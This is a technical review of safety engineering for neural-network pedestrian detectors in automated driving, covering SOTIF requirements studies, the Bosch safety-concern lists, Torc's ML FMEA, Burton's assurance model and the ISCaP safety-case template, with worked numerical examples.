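Participants also had trouble deciding what quality to require. One wondered whether a recall of 100 percent would be good enough if precision were only 50 percent. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain a pedestrian. A detector with those scores would find all 1,000 pedestrians in a test set but also report 1,000 who were not there. Participants could not share their companies' targets because of confidentiality.

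One study participant described clients who wrote clear requirements for annotation accuracy but then supplied data that made those requirements basically impossible to meet.

One way to get reasonable requirements for each component is redundancy. A participant described using several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that all of them are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. How much this helps depends on whether they fail together. For two detectors A and B,

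P(both miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A misses)

If detectors A and B each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. If B misses a fifth of the pedestrians A misses, perhaps because low sun affects both, the joint rate is one in 5,000, which is 200 times worse. The team can relax the requirement on each detector only as far as it can show that the failures are independent.

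### Edge cases, data and leaving the ODD

Many participants worked from scenarios because they could not write a full specification in advance. They began with rough requirements, tested the system in simulation or on the road, and revised the requirements based on how it behaved. This approach suits common situations better than edge cases, which are rare and may be missed in a study of typical data. Engineers have difficulty safely collecting enough real examples of a dangerous edge case, and without them they cannot simulate it realistically.

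It is also unclear when the collection is complete. One participant asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians. A team could group the examples by the size of the bounding box, by the surroundings or by what is visible inside the box, and it would reach a different conclusion about whether it had enough variety with each grouping.

Edge cases also lead to bad labels. Annotators may overlook people in images of a rainy night, or disagree about which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. A network trained on such labels learns the errors too, and testing it on images with the same labeling errors will not reveal them. Participants reported that companies could not write a detailed specification for annotators in one go, so they developed it with their suppliers by trial and error.

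The ODD helps with part of this. Engineers can sort camera images by the conditions in the ODD, such as night or snow, and collect more images of the scarce ones. But the vehicle also has to detect when it is leaving the ODD. Habibullah and colleagues list this "ODD exit detection" as a challenge because developers must decide what the car should detect, how, and how accurately. For example, an emergency braking function that needs daylight or street lighting must detect when a road is too dark. If its limit is too strict, it will switch off under bridges, and if the limit is too loose, it will stay on when the camera can no longer detect people. Waymo's trouble with unforecast flooding in Atlanta was a failure of ODD exit detection.

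These reports conflict more with ISO 26262 than with SOTIF. The participant who rejected step-by-step breakdown named the V-model, which ISO 26262 relies on, while SOTIF already expects developers to return to the specification after testing. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) states that both standards assume complete requirements specifications. That is too strong for SOTIF, which counts insufficiencies of specification among the causes of hazards and so allows for the gaps the participants described.

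### Requirements that go out of date

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied what happens to requirements after engineers write them down. Between March and June 2025, nearly three years after the 2022 standard appeared, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. They use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated, and that cause more work the longer a team leaves them.

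Semantic drift occurs when the documented requirements no longer match what the system does. Suppose a team retrains its pedestrian detector, and the overall miss rate falls from 4 to 3.5 percent while the rate for children rises from 5 to 7 percent. If the requirement covers only the overall rate, the new network passes. A machine-learning engineer in the study said that a regression must be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. To apply that rule, someone has to decide and document beforehand how to weigh missed children against missed adults.

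Another form is a validation backlog, which builds up when developers release software faster than others can check it. New sensors add to the backlog. For example, a camera with a different field of view changes the data going into the software that combines camera, radar and lidar, so engineers have to recalibrate that software. Requirements also increase with the number of markets. An engineering manager reported that tests once came only from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new-car safety, but now differ from country to country.

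The 2023 study mostly concerns the difficulty of writing requirements at all, although a participant remarked that they are never static. Saeeda and Abraham's main addition is to describe teams that have requirements and test evidence, but find that both lose value as the network, sensors and rules change. An update can therefore invalidate a SOTIF safety case that was sound at release.

The study's evidence on the standards themselves is thin. It concludes that rapidly changing standards leave companies with outdated certification evidence, but the only supporting quotation is an architect's definition of SOTIF. It also lists ISO 21448 and SOTIF as if they were separate standards, and it infers a verification backlog from a participant's remark that computing will move to quantum machines. The study does not measure how common each kind of debt is or what it costs, and it does not trace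 any debt to a crash or a failed assessment.

The two studies are also less independent than their dates suggest. Both research teams worked mainly at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. Employees of two Swedish firms, Zenseact and Kognic, co-wrote the first study, and employees of both were interviewed for the second. Saeeda and Abraham report 13 companies, though their list of interviewees names 11. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence about perception work in and around the Swedish car industry, but weaker evidence about practice in China or the United States.

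### A safety assessment of Apollo

Outsiders can examine an open-source system's design directly, without relying on what interviewees choose to tell them. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) is a published set of working documents from a safety assessment of Apollo 7.0, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The assessors examined Apollo's perception system for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway.

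The assessors first described that stretch of road as the ODD. They then carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment to set safety goals for the whole system, each with a risk level. To turn these into goals for individual components, they used fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. From the component goals they derived two lists of safety requirements, one for traditional software and one for learned components. For each requirement, they listed design choices that could satisfy it, searched Apollo's perception documents and code for those choices, and recorded a verdict with the reason.

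This breakdown, which one of the Swedish interviewees considered impossible, goes as far as separate requirements for the learned parts. The assessors had an easier task because they dealt with one short road and did not have to decide how annotators should label a pedestrian. Still, their procedure shows that a team can write reviewable requirements for a perception system without first specifying everything it might encounter.

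The steps from hazard analysis to risk levels to component goals come from ISO 26262. The separate list for learned components goes beyond ordinary software faults and may overlap with SOTIF, but the verdicts are about the design. A system designed with two sensors and a plausibility check can still fail to detect people when the sun is low. To meet SOTIF, a developer would also need an acceptance criterion and evidence of how often the finished system behaves dangerously on that road.

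### What the research literature offers

If engineers lack methods, the reason could be that researchers have not proposed any. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, tested this by searching six databases and some other sources for work on SOTIF in automated driving. They narrowed the results in stages:

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
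|---|---|---|
| Search results | | 1,014 |
| Duplicates | 239 | 775 |
| Non-English titles, papers from before 2018, and whole proceedings or books | 225 | 550 |
| Off-topic titles and abstracts, or no access to the full text | 346 | 204 |
| Failed a question about peer review, usefulness or SOTIF content | 108 | 96 |
| Extended versions and papers that added little | 44 | 51 |

The last line should leave 52, but this small discrepancy does not affect the result. The search terms matter more because a paper had to match both "automated driving" and "Automated Driving System (ADS)", which could have excluded work on a single driver-assistance function or on pedestrian detectors in general.

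Patel and colleagues sorted the papers into five themes: combining SOTIF with functional safety, dealing with uncertainty, identifying hazards and assessing risk, safety requirements for learned perception, and analysing scenarios. Their summary cites six to eight works under each theme, so none looks neglected by count alone. The papers cover the steps of the SOTIF process less evenly. Engineers can choose among several techniques for finding hazards and dangerous scenarios. No theme is devoted to field observation after release or to setting acceptance criteria, though one of the hazard papers proposes a quantitative risk norm.

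A count of methods also overstates what a car maker can use. One of the hazard-analysis methods in the review concerns driver assistance on railways. A framework for monitoring the ODD had not been tested in real traffic. A method that combines safety analysis with simulation had been applied to one emergency braking system, and its developers wanted real-world validation. A technique for quantifying SOTIF validation used a simplified model of lane keeping, and a study of how fog affects object detection covered no other weather. The methods' own developers reported most of these limits, which makes the limits credible. They suggest that many of the methods had been demonstrated once, under favourable conditions, and had not yet been tried in a production project.

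### No method, no agreement or no use

An engineer who complains that SOTIF has no methods for learned components could mean that nobody has invented any, that several exist but the profession hasn't agreed on one, or that good ones exist but companies don't use them. In the first case, researchers have to supply a method. In the second, standards committees and assessors can settle on one, and in the third, managers can give their staff the training and time to apply the existing methods.

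For some tasks, no method exists. Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian", and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that engineers therefore cannot fully verify perception, so their tests remain incomplete. The participant who asked how to measure coverage for children had run into the same limit, which more training or a stricter standard would not remove.

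Lack of agreement explains more of the gap in hazard and scenario analysis, where the 2025 review found several competing techniques. It also affects how companies organise the work. The 2021 review of testing cites the ISO 26262 procedure for a "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops before it knows the vehicle. The supplier states its assumptions about the vehicle, and the car maker later checks that they hold. The review presents this only as a hint of how to organise the development of a perception system. A supplier and a car maker would still have to agree which assumptions to state about weather, speed or permitted misses.

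The evidence is weakest for the explanation that companies neglect usable methods. Habibullah and colleagues believe training is part of the problem, because data scientists without a software background often build the learned components. Saeeda and Abraham describe teams that postpone checks as new versions arrive, which suggests that they lack time more than techniques. Neither study reports which published SOTIF methods its participants had tried and rejected. Companies may also keep their own methods confidential, as the Swedish participants did with their numerical targets, and outside researchers would then wrongly conclude that no method exists.

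## Bosch's list of safety concerns and Torc's failure analysis of the training process

Some companies publish methods for finding weaknesses in a learned component. Engineers at Bosch, the car-parts supplier, listed ways a perception neural network can become unsafe. Engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, took a method that factories use to prevent defects and applied it to training a network. Both groups address the SOTIF step in which a developer searches for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

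### How a concern leads to a missed pedestrian

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm a system's safety. A concern can lead to a functional insufficiency, which produces a wrong output when a triggering condition occurs.

In the earlier example of a detector trained only on summer images, the concern is that those images do not represent the ODD, which includes winter. The insufficiency is that the network is bad at recognising people in heavy clothing. The triggering condition is someone in a long padded coat with the hood up, and the wrong output is an image with no box around that person.

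ISO's account of SOTIF starts with the insufficiency, and the Bosch engineers add its cause. A team can often remove that cause before anyone knows the triggering condition. This helps because a network responds to pixel values, not to the coats and shadows that people see, so a list of difficult scenes drawn from experience will miss some that are difficult for the network.

Willers and colleagues also list some concerns that don't fit this chain, because they make a network hard to assess rather than causing it to fail. A badly chosen test set, for example, can hide the fact that the network misses people.

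### The nine concerns and what to do about them

The list has nine concerns and ten ways to mitigate them. Three concerns relate to data: training images that do not match the ODD, a world that changes after training, and poor labels.

Data can fail to match the ODD because weather conditions are missing or because the camera sits at a slightly different angle in each car. Willers and colleagues propose that the team first specify what the data must contain, including road types, objects, mounting tolerances and the ageing of sensors, and then check how often each item occurs in the recordings. Because this specification covers only what people can name, the team should also search the raw images for gaps, for instance with a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, so engineers can compare images without naming their contents.

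The world can change after training, for example when manufacturers bring out vehicles that look unlike any in the training data. The remedy is to send new data from the road back to the developer, who retrains and validates the network and then updates the cars. The Bosch engineers warn that a network that keeps learning inside the car creates other problems, because the car has little computing power for validating it and hardly any labelled data.

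They recommend written labeling guidelines and checks that annotators follow them. They also recommend that annotators record conditions such as the weather, so that software can count how many images show rain.

Three more concerns are about how networks behave. One is that people cannot interpret a network, which makes it hard to use established methods such as fault tree analysis. The Bosch engineers suggest heatmaps as a partial remedy, but they have reservations similar to those of Mohseni and colleagues.

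Behaviour in rare and dangerous situations is also unknown. A person lying in the road might not appear in millions of kilometres of recordings. If the team stages such scenes and adds them to its main test set, the result no longer estimates performance on the road, because such scenes are then too common in the test. A separate test set avoids this problem, but the team still can't be sure which situations are unusual for the network. Willers and colleagues combine several approaches:

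- targeted tests based on catalogues of known difficulties for computer vision
- search algorithms that vary the conditions until the network fails
- test drives that may reveal unknown problems by chance
- close analysis of the results, including correct detections with high uncertainty, which may have been luck

The last concern about behaviour is brittleness, a large change in output after a small change in input. The input change can come from noise, fog or an attacker. An attacker needs access to the car's image memory to alter pixels directly, but anyone can put a printed sticker on a sign. Developers therefore have to state which attacks they expect before choosing a defence. Researchers had broken many defences soon after publication, and in 2020 the Bosch engineers knew of only two approaches that worked to some degree and had some acceptance.

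One concern is that a network can give a wrong detection a high confidence score, so the car cannot rely on the score when deciding whether to slow down or give more weight to its radar.

The remaining two concerns are about testing. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if a team splits them randomly into training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of training images and the score will be too high. A team that keeps adjusting the network until the network passes the test also fits it to the test set. Willers and colleagues recommend recording test data on other days and in other places, and keeping the final test set unseen until the end.

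Common metrics can also mislead because they treat every pedestrian alike. At 30 km/h, missing someone 500 metres away hardly matters, but the usual miss rate counts this person in the same way as someone directly in front of the car. The Bosch engineers expect such averages to make a network look less safe than it is. The opposite can happen too, as in this invented comparison of two detectors:

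| Detector | Missed among 300 nearby pedestrians | Missed among 700 distant pedestrians | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90 | 9.3% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 4.0% |

Detector B has the better average but misses ten times as many of the people the car might hit. Willers and colleagues would measure performance only on objects relevant to safety, and would treat missing an object in several consecutive images as worse than missing it in one.

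### Why nine concerns became fourteen

Bosch engineers later revised the list after discussions with experts in safety and automated driving. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe fourteen concerns in four categories:

| Category | Concern in the revised list | Relation to the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail | Split from the data-mismatch concern |
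| Open world | Data do not cover the ODD | Split from the data-mismatch concern |
| Open world | The world changes over time | Same |
| Data | Information leaks between training and test data | Same |
| Data | Poor labels | Same |
| Data | Biases in the data | Split from the data-mismatch concern |
| Data | Development data differ from what the car records | Split from the data-mismatch concern |
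| Network | Side effects of choices made in building the model | New |
| Network | Difficulty of measuring uncertainty | Extended |
| Network | Brittleness | Same |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | Same |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation do not match | New |
| Evaluation | Metrics ignore safety | Extended |
| Evaluation | Unknown outputs in rare cases | Same |

Most of the list's growth comes from splitting the old concern about data that do not match the real world into four. The split is useful because the four concerns need different people and remedies. For example, a data engineer can replace training images that come from another camera model, but a developer cannot prevent cities from suddenly filling with electric scooters and has to watch for such changes. Some methods for detecting change work for both problems, but Abrecht and colleagues prefer overlapping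 concerns to a broad one that hides this difference.

The two new concerns cover gaps in the 2020 list. Willers and colleagues treated training as a black box, so their list left out harm caused by training decisions. A common loss function, for example, penalises mistaking a bus for a truck as heavily as mistaking a person for road. Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on deliberately disturbed images to make it less brittle, can also make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

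The concern about intention and implementation resembles the semantic gap. Two networks can reach the same loss and still have quite different weaknesses, because the loss describes only part of what the developers want. Abrecht's team at Bosch included this concern because safety engineers and machine-learning engineers have to work it out together, though some of the team's colleagues might consider it a matter for systems engineers.

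They also narrowed the definition of a concern to the source of a functional insufficiency in the network. This fits ISO's 2022 vocabulary better, but it doesn't fit everything on their list. Leaked test data and incomprehensibility mainly prevent engineers from seeing an insufficiency rather than cause one. A team that follows the definition strictly might leave these two concerns out, so the list is a better guide than the definition.

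### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of finding out what could go wrong before it does. A process FMEA applies it to the steps of making something. For example, if a factory worker tightens the bolts on a brake, the team asks how this step could fail (a bolt is too loose), what would follow (the brake comes off), what could cause the failure (a worn wrench) and how anyone would notice (an inspector tests one brake in fifty).

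The team then rates the severity of the effect, S, the likelihood of occurrence, O, and the difficulty of detection, D. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = S · O · D

On scales from 1 to 10, it ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

The detection scale is easy to get backwards. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA to text-to-image systems, gave 10 to the failures that people are least likely to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) gives the scale in the opposite direction. An RPN calculated that way would rank an obvious failure above a hidden one.

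A more basic weakness of the RPN is that a failure rated 10, 2 and 5 gets the same score as one rated 5, 4 and 5, although the first could kill someone and the second might be a nuisance. Many car makers now use "action priority" tables, which give more weight to severity.

### Torc's version for the making of a network

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, a 2025 paper by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, treats the development of a network as a process of this kind, with the finished model as its product. Five of the six engineers who wrote it work at Torc and one works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They had noticed that the standards call for such an analysis without explaining how to do it. For example, an annex of the 2022 SOTIF standard describes the need to analyse the off-line training of machine-learning algorithms, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on artificial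 intelligence and functional safety, lists process-level FMEA but gives little guidance.

Their method divides development into eleven steps. For each step they describe several possible failures and a mitigation for most of them, including these:

| Step | Possible failure | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | A late request leads to images from the wrong season | State the season, place and time of day in the request |
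| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample varied situations, including rare ones |
| 3. Ingest data | Imported data are incomplete or inaccurate | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reach the training set | Check the data's structure automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the choice of input features |
| 6. Train model | The model learns peculiarities of its training data (overfitting) | Train and test on different parts of the data in turn (cross-validation) |
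| 7. Tune model | Poor settings reduce performance | Search the possible settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on one metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody notices that performance is falling | Log outputs and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts after release | Monitor for drift and retrain |

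The first five steps are about data, and for these the Torc engineers add hazards that the Bosch lists do not spell out. Sensors can record at slightly different times, messages can get lost, firmware updates can change the format, and dirt can cover a lens. If a car travels at 60 km/h and its lidar clock is 50 milliseconds off, a stationary pedestrian appears about 0.8 metres too near or too far. A team that uses the lidar to place labels in camera images would then train the network on wrong positions. Comparing two sensors, as Schmitt and colleagues recommend, can reveal such an error before training begins.

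Some of the other mitigations are weaker. The written mitigation for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune its settings, but tuning does not replace a bad algorithm. Automated selection of input features suits tables of numbers better than camera images, from which a neural network learns its own features. Cross-validation does not reveal overfitting if neighbouring images from the same drive are split between the parts, a concern about test data that is also on Bosch's list. The order of the last steps is also odd for a car, because a developer has to validate a safety-critical model before customers depend on it.

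### A complete row for missing night-time pedestrians

The Torc engineers put the method into a spreadsheet template that anyone can download. They filled in the columns for the development step, the failure mode, its possible causes and the current best practice in advance. The team using the template adds the effect on the vehicle, the three ratings, the RPN, the recommended action and an owner. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of different ways a step can fail.

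Consider the emergency braking system whose ODD includes streets with lighting at night. The team has labelled 100,000 pedestrians, but only 1,200 of them appear in images taken after dark. The row below uses the template's fields, with invented entries and ratings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Development step | Collect data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data on pedestrians at night |
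| Effect on the vehicle | The car does not brake for a person on a lit street at night |
| Severity | 10 |
| Cause | Test drivers recorded mostly during office hours |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Current practice | Varied sampling routes; a test set taken from the same recordings |
| Detection | 8 |
| RPN | 480 |
| Recommended action | Count pedestrians by light level, record on other streets at night, and report night-time misses separately |
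| Owner | Head of data collection |

The detection rating is high because the existing test would barely show the problem. Suppose the test set has 10,000 pedestrians, 120 of them at night, and the network misses 3 percent by day and 25 percent at night. It then misses about 296 by day and 30 at night, an overall rate of 3.3 percent. If a fifth of the pedestrians that customers' cars encounter appear at night, the rate on the road is

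0.8 · 3% + 0.2 · 25% = 7.4%

After the new recordings, the team might lower the occurrence rating to 2 and the detection rating to 3. Severity would stay at 10 because a collision would be just as bad, so the RPN would fall to 60.

These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Mississippi State University's rating guide, *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, recommends averaging when two team members choose adjacent categories, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. In the row above, an occurrence rating of 2 gives an RPN of 160, a 4 gives 320 and a 6 gives 480, so one person's opinion could move the failure a long way up or down the list.

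Occurrence is also hard to rate because the Mississippi guide ties it to defects per million opportunities. A factory can count these because it makes many brakes, but a team may build only one training set. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traditional ratings were ambiguous for machine learning and introduces its own criteria for severity, occurrence and detection.

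### Linking each cause to evidence

A completed row identifies what the team should fix, but an RPN of 60 doesn't show that the car is safe enough. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) connects causes like those in the Bosch and Torc lists to the evidence a safety case needs. It traces a cause through an insufficiency to an error in the network's output. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not catch it.

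He defines safe behaviour as a contract. Whenever an input meets a set of assumptions A about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, the system's output must meet a set of guarantees G. For a pedestrian detector, G might set a minimum distance for detection and a maximum number of consecutive misses. No team can prove this for every possible image, so Burton requires only that it holds often enough:

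P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability. Because nobody knows exactly how likely each input is on the road, a team has to measure failures on a sample instead:

λ = (tested inputs that meet A but violate G) / (tested inputs that meet A)

This treats every tested input as equally likely. In the night-time example, the team therefore measures a failure rate of 3.3 percent when the true rate is 7.4 percent. Burton wants test inputs to reflect the expected mix of conditions for this reason, and doesn't accept a measured failure rate as sufficient evidence by itself.

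Burton adds three more categories of evidence. Tests of particular weaknesses show how errors spread across conditions. Measures during operation catch some of the remaining errors, and measures during design remove their causes. He assigns metrics to the measures in an example analysis for pedestrian detection. For missed pedestrians that result from poor generalisation, the design measure is a balanced training set, and its metric is coverage of a model of the ODD. The operational measure is a comparison with sensor data, and its metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that the measure detects.

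The team with too few night-time images could both retrain the network and compare its output with radar. If retraining reduces the night-time miss rate to 5 percent and the radar comparison catches 80 percent of those misses, the remaining miss rate is 1 percent. The team can compare that rate with what the braking function needs. It can't do the same with the RPN, which is the product of three subjective ratings.

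Burton's scheme still depends on an inference that he calls a "leap of faith". A network may pass every individual test and still fail too often on the road, because the tests missed something or because the measured properties have little to do with accidents. He asks researchers to show that their methods reduce safety-related failures as well as improve a metric. His own example doesn't show this, since it contains no measurements and leaves each project to set the critical distance, the number of images and the required detection rate.

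### Do the lists cover the important causes?

Abrecht and colleagues call their list comprehensive. The main evidence for this is that safety experts discussed and refined it over several years. A German research project on safe AI for automated driving also used the earlier concerns to organise its safety argument, which suggests engineers found them practical. But the 2020 and 2024 teams both worked at Bosch and share two members, so the later list is not an independent check on the earlier one.

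Comparing the lists is a better check. The Bosch engineers named poor labels as a concern in 2020, but Torc's 2025 method had no labelling step and mentioned labels mainly as something to clean up before training. A team could have completed all eleven steps without asking how annotators drew the bounding boxes. The 2026 version adds a step for constructing ground truth, the answers developers use to train and test a model. It also adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at system level. Without this step, the team has little basis for its severity ratings.

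These changes show that outside experience can improve a list, and that a team could have completed the earlier versions and still missed something important. Both lists are limited in scope. The Bosch revision covers perception networks that are trained by supervised learning and process each input without memory of earlier ones. It leaves out systems in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Abrecht and colleagues write that such systems bring additional challenges.

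Nobody can prove that a list of safety concerns is complete for an open world, but researchers could test the list against known failures. They could collect a few hundred perception failures from different companies and try to trace each to a listed concern. If many had causes that weren't on the list, it would need another entry. If almost all fell under "data do not cover the ODD", that entry would be too broad to guide anyone. Neither Bosch paper reports such a test.

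### Why a remedy may not work in the next car

Abrecht and colleagues expect that other projects can reuse their safety concerns but not the mitigations, because mitigations depend on the system and task. This is partly why they shifted the focus of the 2024 paper from solutions to problems.

For example, an object tracker, which follows a pedestrian from one image to the next, might be able to bridge half a second of missed detections. In that time a car travels about 4 metres at 30 km/h but about 14 metres at 100 km/h, so the same tracker may be adequate in a city but not on a country road. Night-time recordings from a truck may also be of little use for a car, because the truck's camera sits higher and records pedestrians from a different angle.

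The remedy also depends on the cause of the error. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on it, or because the training data contained no sign of that design. Adding images of that design to the training data may help in the second case but would do little in the first.

Like remedies, ratings do not transfer well from one project to another. *Introducing The ML FMEA* leaves them for each team to fill in. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes a simplified FMEA for finding lesions in medical scans, but warns readers not to use its values as a reference for a real analysis.

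Even in the same car, it's unclear when a mitigation is good enough. Willers and colleagues said this was an open question for every concern on their list and hoped standards committees would gather experience and agree on thresholds.

### Has either method found real defects?

The 2020 Bosch paper explains which mitigations might address which concerns, but it reports no experiment in which engineers applied the list to a network and counted the problems they found. The 2024 revision cites experiments on individual problems, such as the effect of weather on a network that estimates depth. These experiments are evidence that the concerns are real, but they do not show whether the list helps a team find more of them.

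Torc's first paper left a proof of concept to future work. The 2026 follow-up includes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and its abstract describes the method as "proven" and "practice-driven". The abstract doesn't report how many defects the method found, how it compares with other methods, or any change in a vehicle's failure rate.

A controlled trial of the lists would not be very difficult. Researchers could take a sound data set and plant defects in it, for example by removing most night-time pedestrians, copying test images into the training set and shifting some labels. Several teams would then look for the defects, half of them using one of the lists and half using their usual methods. Researchers would compare how many defects each group found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. The trial would be less useful for assessing how well the lists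 catch defects that nobody knows how to plant, which are the ones SOTIF places in Area 3.

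## The ISCaP template for deriving detector requirements from vehicle hazards

Burton's contract leaves each project to decide how many images in a row a pedestrian detector may miss. The number is hard to choose because acceptance criteria are stated in collisions, but detectors are tested on boxes in images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies this gap in an earlier safety-case template. The template's sample claims are that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template has no step connecting these claims, so an engineer can't tell whether raising 87 percent to 90 would prevent any crashes.

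Salay and Czarnecki, who had earlier compared ISO 26262 with machine learning, proposed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) with colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the parts supplier Denso. This template helps developers with the missing step, which in SOTIF terms is deriving a performance target for the learned component from an acceptance criterion for the vehicle.

### Why a high average precision does not show that a car is safe

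Researchers often rank detectors by average precision. They count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps a labelled box by more than a set amount, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If p(r) is the precision at recall r as the confidence threshold changes, average precision is the area under the curve:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

Average precision covers every confidence threshold, although the detector in a car runs at only one. It also ignores the order of the images. Suppose a test set contains 100 approaches to a pedestrian, with 20 images each. Detector A misses one image in every approach, and detector B misses all 20 images in five approaches. Both miss 100 of 2,000 images, so both have a recall of 95 percent, and their average precision can be identical. A car with detector A would brake for all 100 pedestrians, but a car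 with detector B would not react to five of them.

The direction of an error also matters, because a vehicle brakes early if the car ahead appears two metres too close and late if it appears two metres too far away. According to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), the KITTI benchmark's overlap measure and the nuScenes benchmark's distance measure treat many kinds of error alike. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that leaves out hidden objects and rejects any detection that places an object's nearest surface more than a set margin too far away. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes into one safety score. On the DeepAccident data set, this score captured dangerous errors that conventional metrics had missed.

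Such metrics rank detectors more sensibly, but a project also needs a pass mark. Gauerhof's dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, argues that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough. A detector with a lower average score may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

### Three arguments and a way of drawing them

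With ISCaP, a team divides the safety case into three arguments. The system-level argument covers the whole vehicle and contains the hazard analysis, estimates of how often each dangerous situation occurs, and a limit on the crashes that detector errors may cause. The component-level argument covers only the detector, with test results and data checks as evidence that it performs as required. AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case, is one way to build this argument. In the linking argument, the team shows that a detector with the required performance keeps the vehicle within the crash limit. ISCaP provides a template for the linking argument only.

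Salay and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard graphical notation for safety cases. Each rectangle contains a goal, a claim such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its lane". Arrows lead from it to narrower goals. A parallelogram between them contains the strategy, the reason the narrower goals together establish the wider one. Circles at the bottom contain the evidence, called "solutions" in GSN. Boxes with rounded ends give context, such as the definition of the ODD, and ovals give assumptions. An "away goal" refers to a claim in another part of the safety case, so engineers can connect the three arguments without drawing them on one page.

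The strategies in ISCaP are mathematical relations between probabilities, whereas those in many safety cases are informal judgements. The top claim in ISCaP therefore follows if the evidence and the assumptions hold. The team needs judgement only at the bottom of the diagram, to generalise from test results.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

The link depends on what Salay and colleagues call a hazardous misperception pattern. A misperception is an image for which the detector's output differs from the truth. A misperception pattern describes sequences of such errors, such as all drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of the images.

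The team makes a hazardous pattern by combining two conditions. The first describes a driving scenario in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash, such as when the car is waiting to turn left and another car is approaching. The second describes every sequence of misperceptions that would lead the car to take that action. In the left-turn scenario, the detector might miss the approaching car for several images or place it too far away.

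The braking system from earlier sections can serve as an example, with invented figures. The car travels at v = 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), brakes at a = 7 m/s² and takes t = 0.3 seconds to begin braking after a detection. Its stopping distance is

v · t + v² / (2a) = 4.2 + 13.8 ≈ 18 metres

If a pedestrian in the lane becomes visible at 40 metres, the car can travel another 22 metres, for about 1.6 seconds, before it must react. A camera running at 10 images a second records about 15 in that time. The detector can miss the pedestrian in one image and still find them in the next, but if it misses them in all 15, the car can no longer stop in time.

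The team can turn this into a requirement, again with an invented limit:

> When a pedestrian in the lane becomes visible at 40 metres and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the detector shall report the pedestrian in at least one of the first 15 images, in all but one of 100,000 such encounters.

The number 15 applies only to this scenario. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, the car has 2 metres to spare, so the detector can miss only about one image. Missing more images also makes the crash worse. In the 40-metre scenario, if the detector misses 20 images before finding the pedestrian, the car still hits them at about 32 km/h. Salay and colleagues would handle such differences with a parallel argument for each level of severity, each with its own pattern and limit.

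### From a limit on crashes to a score on images

The top goal in ISCaP limits the probability that misperceptions cause a crash. The team divides this limit, γ, among the hazardous patterns like a budget and keeps a share for patterns that nobody has listed:

γ ≥ γ(unlisted) + γ(1) + γ(2) + …

For a pattern with scenario S and misperception sequence M, the probability of a crash is

P(S) · P(M | S) · P(crash | S and M)

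The team takes the first factor, how often the scenario occurs, from the system-level argument. It can set the last factor to 1, which assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash. It must also show that misperceptions cannot cause a crash in S without M, because the formula would otherwise omit some crashes.

The middle factor depends mostly on the detector. Because hazardous sequences are rare, the team divides the scenario further by "perception-only conditions" such as lighting, which affect what the detector finds but not how the car has to drive. If O(j) stands for these conditions,

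P(M | S) = Σ P(M | S, O(j)) · P(O(j) | S)

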